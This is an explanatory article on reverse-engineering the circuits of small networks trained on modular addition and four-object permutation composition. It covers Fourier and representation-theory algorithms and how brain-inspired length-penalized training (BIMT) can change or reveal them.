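# Length-penalized networks and reverse-engineered circuits on modular addition and permutation tasks

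## What are the two tasks, and what mathematics do they rest on?

Modular addition and the composition of permutations are standard tasks in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its weights and internal activity. They became standard because mathematicians understand both operations completely, and each has so few possible inputs that researchers can run a trained network on all of them.

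Several groups have trained networks on such tasks in the ordinary way, then worked out from the finished weights how the networks reach their answers. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) instead changed the training with a method called brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. The resulting networks have few enough strong connections to draw on a page. *Seeing Is Believing*, their paper, reports 100 percent accuracy on both tasks, with and without BIMT.

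Two kinds of training yield networks that solve the same task perfectly, but we can't tell from their scores whether the networks learned the same method. Networks can give the same correct answers using different methods, just as a person who can add and a printed table of sums agree on every sum in the table.

### The two tasks

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clock arithmetic, for example, is addition modulo 12. Liu and colleagues used the prime 59, so the numbers run from 0 to 58, and 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. There are 59² = 3,481 ordered pairs of inputs, each with one correct answer out of 59 possible answers.

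The second task concerns the 24 ways of rearranging four objects. We can write each permutation as the row it makes from 1234, so 4321 reverses the row and 3214 swaps the objects in the first and third places. Composing two permutations means applying one after the other, usually starting with the one on the right. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) works through the product of 4321 and 3214. The swap turns 1234 into 3214, and the reversal turns that into 4123. In the other order the result is 2341, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

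In both tasks, the network has to fill in the multiplication table of a group. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59 (the cyclic group of 59 elements), and the 24 permutations form the group S₄ under composition. The table for S₄ has 24² = 576 entries.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced this way of posing the problem in *Grokking*, using part of the table for training and leaving the rest blank. Every element appears as an arbitrary symbol. The symbol for 40 doesn't indicate that it is a number or that 41 comes next, and the symbol for 3214 doesn't indicate which objects move. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo 58 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 59 are therefore the same task for a network, because the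 two tables differ only in the names of the symbols. Any structure found inside a trained network must come from the pattern of the table.

The ordinarily trained networks in the literature mostly learned bigger tables than the two above. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs. For permutations, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concentrated on S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects, and Stander and colleagues studied S₅ and S₆, which has 720 permutations. These networks therefore usually differ from the length-penalized ones in modulus or group as well as in training. The difference in modulus is probably harmless, since one prime behaves much like another, but the difference in group is less so because S₄ has a peculiarity that the larger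 groups lack.

### What the networks have in common

A symbol enters as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the symbol. The first layer of weights turns it into an embedding, a vector that represents the symbol in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues use embeddings of 32 numbers, which start out random and are learned during training. An embedding neuron is one coordinate of this vector. It can be treated as a function that assigns a value to each of the 59 numbers or each of the 24 permutations. Almost all the mathematics below describes such functions.

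One or more hidden layers come next. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Liu and colleagues join the embeddings of a and b end to end and feed the resulting 64 numbers into two hidden layers. Nanda and colleagues used a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, while Chughtai and colleagues mainly used a plain network with one hidden layer.

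The last layer outputs one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, so there are 59 logits for addition modulo 59 and 24 for S₄. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit. Training converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct answer.

The network needs the nonlinear step to get every answer right. Without it, every logit would be the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b. The logit of the correct answer, summed over all pairs (a, b), would then equal the same sum for the answer that is one too high, because each part takes the same values in both sums. The correct answer therefore could not have the highest logit for every pair. Any network that adds perfectly has to combine information about a and b somewhere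 in its hidden layers, and much of the work on these circuits concerns how it does so.

Researchers train a network on a random portion of the table and test it on the rest. A network that had only memorized its training pairs would do about as well as guessing on the test pairs, so a high test score is evidence that it has found some pattern. Liu and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the table, about 2,785 pairs for addition and 461 for S₄, whereas Chughtai and colleagues used 40 percent and Nanda and colleagues used 30 percent.

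Power and colleagues gave the name grokking to a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network fitted the training pairs almost perfectly within a thousand steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the remaining pairs.

Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction at every training step, a thousandth in Nanda and colleagues' settings. It is closely related to an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Power and colleagues found that on S₅, weight decay more than halved the training data networks needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried. "Ordinary" training in this literature generally includes weight decay, so it also puts some pressure on the weights to stay small.

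An L1 penalty adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, so it favours several small weights over one large one. For example, the sum of squares is 4 for a single weight of 2 but 2 for two weights of 1, while the sum of absolute values is 2 in both cases. The L1 penalty also pulls a weight towards zero with the same strength however small the weight becomes, whereas the pull of weight decay fades as the weight shrinks. Weights that contribute little to the task therefore end up at or near zero under an L1 penalty. BIMT builds on this penalty.

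A circuit is a set of parts of a trained network, with the weights that connect them, that produces the network's answers. Reverse-engineering a circuit means finding those parts and describing what each one computes in enough detail to write the procedure as an algorithm. Researchers test the description by comparing the values it predicts with the neurons' actual activity, and by ablation, which means removing part of the network and watching the output. If the description is right, removing the parts it names should ruin the answers, and removing everything else should do little harm.

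### A number as a point on a circle

Power and colleagues made a two-dimensional map of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers formed a ring-like pattern, which there is good mathematical reason to expect.

Each number a can be placed on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Its coordinates are then cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). At frequency 1 with p = 59, the numbers sit around the circle in order, each 1/59 of a turn from the next. At frequency 2, consecutive numbers are 2/59 of a turn apart, and counting from 0 to 58 goes round the circle twice. Because 59 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 58 puts the 59 numbers in 59 different places. This would fail modulo 60, where frequency 2 would put 10 and 40 in the same place.

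Addition then becomes rotation. At frequency 1, the number 40 corresponds to 40/59 of a turn and 30 to 30/59. Together they make 70/59 of a turn. A full turn returns to the starting point, so this ends at 11/59, the position of 11, the remainder when 70 is divided by 59.

The frequencies k and p − k give the same circle traversed in opposite directions, so only (p − 1)/2 frequencies are distinct. That makes 29 for p = 59 and 56 for p = 113. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses p = 23, which gives 11.

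These waves are enough to build any function on the numbers modulo p. For p = 59 there are 29 cosines and 29 sines, and with a constant function they make 59, exactly as many as a function on 59 numbers has values. Every such function f is a unique sum of them, and the discrete Fourier transform computes the amounts:

f̂(k) = Σ f(t) · e^(−2πikt/p), with t running from 0 to p − 1.

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so the complex number f̂(k) measures how much of each wave at frequency k the function contains. The waves at all frequencies form the Fourier basis.

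The Fourier transform shows which frequencies make up an embedding neuron's values. A neuron that responded only to the number 7 would contain all 29 frequencies in equal strength, while one whose values follow cos(2π·3a/59) contains a single frequency. Random values would spread over the whole range of frequencies, so a neuron with one or two strong frequencies is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

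### Subgroups and cosets

For permutations, the maps of Power and colleagues showed clusters, and each cluster was a coset. Cosets are built from a subgroup, which is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. For example, six permutations in S₄ leave object 4 in fourth place: 1234, 2134, 3214, 1324, 3124 and 2314. Applying any two of them in succession also leaves object 4 in fourth place, so the six form a subgroup.

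A coset is the set produced by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. Following each of the six permutations in this subgroup with a swap of the first and fourth places gives a left coset, the six rows with 4 in front. Doing the swap first gives a right coset, the six rows that end in 1. The left cosets sort the 24 permutations into four classes of six by where object 4 ends up, and the right cosets sort them by which object ends up in fourth place.

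Any permutation can be made by a series of swaps of two objects. The series can vary, but for a given permutation the number of swaps is always even or always odd. The sign of a permutation is +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. The 12 even permutations form a subgroup, and the 12 odd ones are its other coset. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so a network can compute the sign of the answer from the signs of the inputs alone.

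For most subgroups, knowing which cosets the two inputs lie in does not determine the coset of their composition. For example, 4231 and 4123 both lie in the coset of rows with 4 in front, but composing 4231 with itself gives 1234, with 4 in the last place, and composing 4123 with itself gives 3412, with 4 in the second place. The inputs' cosets do determine the output's coset when the subgroup is normal, meaning that its left and right cosets coincide. As Stander and colleagues note, for more than four objects the even permutations are the only normal subgroup, apart from the identity alone and the whole group. S₄ has one more, which consists of the identity and the three permutations that swap two separate pairs, 2143, 3412 and 4321.

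The size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group. A group with a prime number of elements, such as the integers modulo 59 under addition, therefore has only two subgroups, the identity alone and the whole group, while S₄ has 30. This difference matters for an algorithm that sorts inputs into cosets. Modulo 60, a network could sort numbers into even and odd and use that to tell whether their sum is even or odd. This fails modulo 59, where 58 and 2 are both even but their sum is 1. The only divisions into cosets modulo 59 put every number in its own class or all of them in one, and neither is useful.

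### Irreps and characters

For groups such as S₄, representations play the role that the circle plays in modular addition. A representation assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to every group element g so that multiplying matrices mirrors the group operation: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). In modular addition, each frequency k gives a representation that assigns to a the rotation of the plane by 2πka/p. Chughtai and colleagues use this example to show that a frequency is a special case of a representation.

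For some representations, a change of coordinates splits all the matrices into the same pattern of smaller diagonal blocks. A representation that can't be split this way is called irreducible, or an irrep for short. Every representation of a finite group is a combination of irreps, and a finite group has only finitely many of them. The character of an irrep maps each group element to the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. For example, a 2×2 matrix that rotates by θ has trace 2cos θ.

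A character of S₄ takes the same value on all permutations that move objects in the same pattern, and four objects allow five patterns. The number of irreps equals the number of patterns, so S₄ has five. The first two are the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign irrep, which assigns each permutation its sign. A third comes from the 4×4 matrices that permute four coordinates. The trace of each matrix is the number of objects that stay in place. These matrices all fix the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing that direction leaves a three-dimensional irrep, the standard one, whose character is the number of unmoved objects minus 1. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign gives a fourth.

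The squares of the irreps' dimensions must add up to the size of the group. The four irreps so far account for 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 20 of the 24, which leaves a single irrep of dimension 2. Its character follows from the rule that the entries in each column except the identity column sum to zero when multiplied by the dimensions of their irreps.

| Irrep | Dimension | Identity (1234) | One swap (2134) | Two separate swaps (2143) | Cycle of three (2314) | Cycle of four (2341) |
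|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations in the class | | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Standard | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Standard × sign | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A character reaches its highest value, the dimension, only where the matrix is the identity matrix. The two-dimensional irrep has the value 2 on the double swaps, so their matrix is the identity, and permutations that differ by a double swap share the same matrix. The two three-dimensional irreps are faithful, meaning that all 24 permutations get different matrices. Liu and colleagues use a geometric form of the standard one, in which each permutation of the numbered corners of a regular tetrahedron is a rotation or reflection of the solid.

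The matrix entries of the irreps play the same role for S₄ as sines and cosines do for the numbers modulo p. The entry at a given row and column of an irrep's matrices is a function on the group. Functions from two different irreps are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their values at each permutation sum to zero over all 24 permutations. Different entries of the same irrep are also orthogonal if its matrices are written as rotations and reflections. The five irreps supply 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 24 such functions, which equals the number of elements in S₄, so every function on the group can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of them.

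Coset membership is one such function. The function that is 1 when object 4 is in front and 0 otherwise is an entry of the 4×4 shuffling matrices, so it equals 1/4 plus a combination of entries from the standard irrep, with nothing from the other three irreps. Once transformed, the values of a neuron that detects this coset would therefore also look like those of a neuron that carries the standard irrep. The sign function, by contrast, is orthogonal to all nine entries of the standard irrep, so no weighted sum of them can reproduce it.

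## How does length-penalized training work, and which of its parts can change an algorithm?

In an ordinary network, a neuron's position within its layer doesn't matter, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, changes neither the network's answers nor the usual penalties. Liu and colleagues conjecture that artificial networks are less modular than brains for this reason. In a brain, position matters because a long connection uses more energy and space than a short one and delays the signal. BIMT similarly penalizes long connections during training.

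The idea of a connection cost predates BIMT. *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) applied it to tiny networks bred with an evolutionary algorithm. BIMT applies it during gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, to make the trained network easier to interpret.

### Positions, lengths and costs

BIMT lays the network out on a plane, with each layer as a horizontal row. In row i, which has nᵢ neurons, neuron j sits at

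(x, y) = (A·j/nᵢ, i·y*).

A is the width of a row and y* is the vertical gap between neighbouring rows. All rows are equally wide, so 59 logits are spaced more closely than 24. Liu and colleagues set A = 2 and y* = 0.5 for both group tasks. The two copies of the embedding, one for each input symbol, occupy the same positions.

The length of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus the vertical gap:

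d = |x₁ − x₂| + y*.

A vertical connection therefore has a length of 0.5, and one that runs from one end of a row to the opposite end of the next has a length of about 2.5. In their preprint, Liu and colleagues multiplied the horizontal distance by A again, although the positions already include it. That would make the longest connection about 4.5, so the journal's formula is the one to use.

Each weight w then costs its length times its absolute value. A weight of 0.8 costs 0.4 on a vertical connection and about 2 on one that crosses the whole row. A bias b, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, costs as much as a weight on a vertical connection. The two totals are

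ℓ_w = Σ d·|w| and ℓ_b = Σ y*·|b|,

and training minimizes

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(ℓ_w + ℓ_b).

Here ℓ_pred is the prediction loss, which falls as the network gives the correct answers higher probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because d is a sum, the penalty on the weights splits into two parts. The first is a plain L1 penalty multiplied by y*. The second penalizes each weight for horizontal distance only. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applies BIMT to recurrent networks and writes the penalty in this split form. Setting A = 0 removes the distance part and leaves only the L1 part, while setting λ = 0 removes the whole penalty.

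On the group tasks, the horizontal part of a length is at most four times the vertical part. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute simple formulas, they used y* = 0.1 with the same A, so the horizontal part could be twenty times the vertical part. Plain L1 therefore makes up a larger share of the penalty on the group tasks than on the formulas.

Training on the group tasks takes 20,000 steps. The penalty strength λ is 0.1 for the first 5,000, 1 for the next 10,000 and 0.1 again for the last 5,000. Liu and colleagues don't explain this schedule. An L1 penalty shrinks useful weights along with useless ones, so the final phase is probably weaker to let the surviving weights grow back.

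These strengths look too high if the connection cost is summed over every weight. A network with all its weights at zero has no connection cost and gives each of the 59 answers the same probability, so its total loss is ln 59 ≈ 4.1. At λ = 1, a network with a connection cost above 4.1 would have a higher total loss, even if it got every answer right. A network with working connections to 59 logits would probably exceed that cost. The published values make more sense if the code averages the cost over the weights, although the formula in the paper is a sum.

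Liu and colleagues draw a trained network as rows of neurons, with a line for every weight. Each line's thickness is proportional to the weight's size relative to the largest weight in the same layer, so the lines for small weights are too thin to see. A drawing that looks sparse therefore means that a few weights in each layer are much larger than the rest, though the rest need not be exactly zero.

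### Swapping neurons

Gradient descent changes weights a little at a time, which makes it bad at moving neurons. Suppose one hidden neuron sits at the right end of its row but connects to an input and an output at the left end, while a neuron at the left end connects to an input and an output at the right end. All four connections are about 2.5 long, so with weights of 1 their total length penalty is about 10. Swapping the two neurons would make the connections vertical and reduce the penalty to 2. BIMT makes this swap in a single step, whereas gradient descent could reach the same arrangement only by shrinking the working weights and growing new ones, which would make predictions worse along the way.

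Trying every order is impossible, since a layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ of them. BIMT instead gives each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights:

s = Σ|w_in| + Σ|w_out|.

Every S = 200 steps, BIMT takes the k = 30 neurons with the highest scores in each layer. For each one, it looks for the swap within the layer that lowers ℓ_w the most, and makes that swap if there is one. A run has about a hundred rounds of swaps. Input and output neurons can move too, but they keep their meanings, so the logit for 11 is still the logit for 11 in its new position. Liu and colleagues note that because BIMT works through one layer at a time, it can't fix tangled connections that involve the layout of the whole network.

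### What the order of the neurons can change

Two kinds of change leave every answer of a network the same, and the penalties respond to them differently.

| Change to the network | Answers | L2 cost | L1 cost | Length cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons in a layer | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Rotate the embedding and rotate the next weights back | Same | Same | Different | Different |

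Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, because each neuron in the next layer sums its inputs and the order of the terms doesn't matter. A swap therefore can't itself turn one algorithm into another. It can affect later training, though, because it changes the lengths of the swapped connections and so how strongly the penalty shrinks their weights. A connection that would have shrunk to near zero at length 2.5 may remain at length 0.5.

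The distance part of the penalty makes training favour some arrangements of neurons over others. Liu and colleagues tested this effect directly in *Growing Brains*. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, on 20 simple cognitive tasks, with the hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid. They grouped neurons by the tasks in which they were active and checked whether members of a group were neighbours, using 10,000 random shuffles of the important neurons for comparison. The groups were much more clustered than in the shuffled versions when networks were trained with BIMT, but just as scattered when they were trained with L1 alone or with no penalty.

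The distance part of the penalty can influence the algorithm as well as the layout, because some functions are easier to lay out than others. If a hidden neuron has equally strong connections to all 59 logits, their average length is about 1 when the neuron is in the middle of its row and about 1.5 when it is at the end. No position brings the average below 1. A neuron that affects only six neighbouring logits can sit right below them, with an average length of about 0.55. For the same total weight, the second neuron's distance penalty is little more than half the first's. The distance part therefore favours solutions in which each hidden neuron affects a few logits over solutions in which each affects all of them, such as those that use waves running through all 59 numbers.

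There is some evidence that the distance part changes more than the layout. Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four numbers, using no penalty, L1 alone, L1 and distance, L1 and swaps, or all three (full BIMT). They then set all weights and biases below a threshold to zero and measured the test loss as they raised the threshold. For a given number of remaining parameters, full BIMT and L1 with distance gave the best results. Neither the number of remaining parameters nor the loss depends on where the neurons are, so adding distance to L1 must have altered the network itself, at least on this small problem. Swaps seem to have added little by this measure, although full BIMT gave the network that was easiest to read, with two separate modules.

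In another experiment, the penalty changed the form of a solution and possibly nothing else. Liu and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two crescent-shaped groups of points. Midway through training, hidden neurons connected to both output logits, but by the end the useful ones connected to only one. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so adding 1 to the first has the same effect as adding ½ to the first and subtracting ½ from the second. An L2 penalty is smaller for the even split, while a plain L1 penalty is the same for both. The length penalty is smallest when the whole weight goes to the nearer output, which could explain why the useful neurons ended up connected to only one. Drawings from the middle and end of training might look like two different circuits, although this difference alone has no effect on the probabilities.

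### What rotating the embedding can change

The embedding allows more freedom than a hidden layer does, because only a weighted sum lies between it and the first hidden neurons. Write e_a for the embedding of a, a row of 32 numbers, and U and V for the weights that lead from the first and second embeddings to the hidden layer. Before the nonlinear step, the hidden neurons receive

e_a U + e_b V + bias.

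Now take any rotation of the 32-dimensional space, given by a matrix Q whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Replace every embedding e with eQ, U with QᵀU and V with QᵀV. For every input a,

(e_a Q)(QᵀU) = e_a U,

and the same holds for b and V. The hidden neurons receive exactly what they received before, so the network computes the same function, even though each embedding neuron may now have quite different values. This doesn't work in the hidden layers. There the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and a rotation would mix the neurons before it acts.

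A rotation doesn't change the length of any vector. The squared entries of the embedding table add up to the squared lengths of its rows, and those of U and V add up to the squared lengths of their columns, so a rotation leaves the L2 penalty unchanged. Under weight decay, a circle of numbers therefore has the same penalty whether it lies on two embedding neurons or across all 32. Researchers usually have to search an ordinarily trained network for its circles, for example with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Even with an L2 penalty, training still depends somewhat on the axes, because Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, adapts the step for each weight separately.

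The L1 cost does change. Suppose the numbers lie on a circle of radius 1 and the circle lies on two neurons, so that a number at angle θ has the embedding (cos θ, sin θ) and zeros elsewhere. The average of |cos θ| around a circle is 2/π, and so is that of |sin θ|. The average L1 size of an embedding is therefore

2/π + 2/π = 4/π ≈ 1.27.

After a random rotation into 32 dimensions, each embedding is still a vector of length 1 but points in a random direction. A typical coordinate has an absolute value of about 0.142, so the 32 absolute values add up to about 4.5. The L1 penalty on the circle is now more than three and a half times as large as before the rotation, while the L2 penalty is still exactly 1. The L1 penalty on the weights in U and V that read the circle also grows, since those weights have to spread over the same 32 neurons.

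An L1 penalty on the embedding can therefore explain why a circle ends up on a pair of neurons. But it has little influence on which number is at the top of the circle, because rotating the circle within the plane of those two neurons barely changes the average.

Liu and colleagues found that the ring structures in their addition network lined up with individual neurons without any post-processing, "probably because embeddings are also regularized with L1". But with more than one frequency, the L1 penalty on the embedding is lower when each neuron mixes frequencies. If two circles of different frequencies are placed on four neurons, one wave per neuron, the average L1 size is 8/π ≈ 2.55. If they are rotated so that each neuron carries an equal mixture of the two frequencies, such as (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂)/√2, the average is about 32/(√2·π²) ≈ 2.29, which is 10 percent lower. This is because the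 sum of two waves is close to zero more often than a single sine wave, which is often near its extreme values.

So the reason for one frequency per neuron has to be in the next weights. If each hidden neuron reads only one of the two frequencies, mixing them in the embedding doubles the number of next weights it needs and makes each one smaller by a factor of √2, so the L1 penalty on those weights rises by 41 percent. The network can also make its embeddings larger and the next weights smaller by the same factor without changing its function. At the best scaling, the combined penalty is proportional to the square root of the product of the two penalties. Mixing multiplies that product by 0.90 × 1.41 ≈ 1.27, so the combined penalty rises by about 13 percent. On this account, the two penalties together keep the frequencies in separate neurons, provided that the hidden neurons specialize. The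 calculation leaves out distance, which should also help, since neurons that work together incur a smaller penalty when they are neighbours.

### How the penalty can favour another algorithm

Reordering and rotation only rearrange a solution that the network could have had anyway. To that extent, the penalty makes an algorithm easier to see without changing it. However, training minimizes the prediction loss and the penalty together, and two algorithms that predict equally well generally incur different penalties. Changing the penalty can therefore change which algorithm has the lower total loss.

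A penalty on the weights could change the algorithm by favouring solutions with fewer parts. The networks for the group tasks have four layers of weights, counting the embedding table. If we ignore biases and the detail of the nonlinear steps, a chain of four weights, one from each layer, affects the output by the product of its weights, so four weights of 1 have an effect of 1. Two parallel chains can have the same total effect if each contributes ½, which requires weights of about 0.84. Using two chains instead of one raises the L1 penalty from 4 to 6.7, or 68 percent, and the sum of squares from 4 to 5.7, or 41 percent. Both penalties therefore favour the single chain, L1 more strongly.

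Unlike the two chains in this example, two frequencies in an addition network are not exact copies. A second frequency can separate answers that the first leaves close together, which lowers the prediction loss. How many frequencies a network keeps depends on whether that reduction exceeds the added penalty, and so on the kind of penalty and λ. A length-penalized network might therefore use fewer frequencies than an ordinary one, or combine them through different steps, even if both use waves.

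The nonlinear function also affects which steps are cheap. In the formula and crescent experiments, Liu and colleagues used SiLU, defined as σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth relative of ReLU. They showed that a single SiLU neuron and a linear term can roughly reproduce a square for x between −1 and 1:

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x).

A network can multiply two waves by computing squares, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. SiLU can approximate a square with few neurons. ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so it needs several neurons to approximate a square, but two ReLU neurons give an absolute value exactly. Whether multiplying waves or taking absolute values needs fewer neurons could therefore depend on the choice of nonlinear function, which is separate from the length penalty. The paper doesn't name the nonlinear function for either group task, so it is unsafe to assume SiLU there.

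The paper is also vague about the embedding table. The formula for ℓ_w covers the layers of weights after the embedding, and the remark about L1 on the embeddings gives neither a strength nor a length. For transformers, Liu and colleagues say that they count the embedding matrix among the layers that BIMT penalizes. The penalty on U and V works as intended only if the embeddings are penalized too. Otherwise, the network could repeatedly double its embeddings and halve U and V, bringing the penalty on those weights close to zero without changing its answers. These are details of the code, and KindXiaoming's GitHub repository, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, has a separate notebook for each experiment, including one for modular addition and one for S₄.

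Training networks with parts of the method turned off could show which part is responsible for a given circuit. Setting A = 0 turns off the distance term, and making S infinite turns off the swaps. For the group tasks, the journal paper reports that networks trained with L1 alone also reach 100 percent accuracy, but the circuits it analyzes come from networks trained with the full method. If the L1 networks had the same circuits with their neurons in scrambled order, the distance term would have changed only how the neurons were arranged.

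The symmetries allow another test, which needs no new training. It searches through the neuron orders and embedding rotations of an ordinarily trained network for the version with the lowest length penalty. Every version gives the same answers, so any structure that appears was already in the network. If the version with the lowest penalty had the same few modules as a length-penalized network, the penalty would have revealed an algorithm that ordinary training also finds. If it were still densely connected, the penalty would have changed the solution in a way that reordering and rotation can't, though only a closer look at the neurons could show whether the algorithm was different or just had fewer parts.

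## How do ordinarily trained networks add modulo a prime?

Ordinarily trained networks mostly add modulo a prime by placing the numbers on circles and adding their angles. Researchers have found this method in transformers, recurrent networks and plain networks with one hidden layer. The networks differ in how they combine the two angles and how many frequencies they use.

### The Fourier algorithm in a transformer

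Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. Each symbol has an embedding of 128 numbers. Four attention heads copy information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons then processes it. The network had memorized its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but it took about 10,000 passes to answer the other pairs correctly.

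Write w for 2πk/p, the angle between consecutive numbers at frequency k. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the ReLU layer multiply these waves and combine the products, using the rules for the sum of two angles:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
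3. The output weights for each possible answer c turn these into
   cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c)).

The result of the third step is 1 if c is the correct answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network does this at a few key frequencies and adds the results, so the logit of c is approximately a weighted sum of the terms cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

In the run that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely, the embedding contained six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the ReLU neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of the cosines and sines at these five frequencies. Each cosine and sine corresponds to a direction in the neurons' activity, and along each of these ten directions the predicted wave in a + b explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single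 frequency explained more than 85 percent of the activity.

Ablations show that the network relies on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers (ln 113 ≈ 4.73).

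The evidence is thinner for the second step. An attention head can multiply because its attention to a symbol scales the information it copies from that symbol, and both can depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads did multiply waves in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mainly strengthened the embeddings. The products at the remaining three frequencies presumably came from the ReLU layer. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described that layer's inputs and outputs, not how it computes one from the other.

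### Why one frequency is not enough

Take 40 + 30 modulo 59 at frequency 1. The correct answer, 11, has a logit of cos 0 = 1. Its neighbours 10 and 12 have logits of cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.9943, so the margin is

1 − cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.0057.

Choosing another frequency doesn't help, because two wrong answers are still right next to the correct one on the circle. At frequency 4, these are the answers that differ from the correct one by 15, because 4 × 15 = 60, which is one more than a full turn of 59.

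Any positive margin gives 100 percent accuracy, so in principle one frequency is enough. But using only one is a poor way to get a low loss. To make the correct answer ten times as probable as its nearest rivals, the network has to separate their logits by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which requires multiplying the wave by about 400. That would require large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

Adding frequencies solves this, because an answer that is close to the correct one on one circle can be far from it on another. Frequencies 1, 4 and 16 make a good illustration, though nobody measured these three in a trained network:

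| Distance from the correct answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 4 | Frequency 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 step | 0.994 | 0.911 | −0.133 | 1.772 |
| 15 steps | −0.027 | 0.994 | 0.911 | 1.878 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are now those 15 steps from the correct one, and the margin is 3 − 1.878 ≈ 1.12, almost 200 times as large as with one wave. Multiplying each wave by about 2 makes the correct answer ten times as probable as any wrong one. Frequencies 1 and 4 without 16 would give a margin of only 0.095. The frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network complement one another in the same way; for example, an answer eight steps off scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

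Several frequencies also protect the network from its own imprecision. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113 and found six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Removing any single one from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4 percent or higher. Removing them one after another eventually broke the network:

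| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

With five waves removed, only the one at frequency 20 was left, and accuracy was 6.2 percent. A perfect wave would still have given every answer correctly, but modulo 113 the correct answer leads by only about 0.15 percent of the wave's height. The waves in Rangamani's network departed from the ideal form by 0.3 to 1.7 percent, which can easily put a wrong answer ahead.

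### Adding with one hidden layer

Transformers can multiply waves in their attention heads, but the networks that Liu and colleagues trained with BIMT are multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads and in which each layer feeds the next. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) gave a complete set of weights that lets a simpler multilayer perceptron add modulo a prime. This network takes the one-hot vectors directly and has one hidden layer and no biases. Each hidden neuron squares its weighted sum.

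A neuron in this construction has one frequency and three phases, which say how far each of its waves is shifted. Its input weights are cos(wa + φ) for the first number and cos(wb + ψ) for the second, and its output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + χ). Squaring the sum of the two input waves gives

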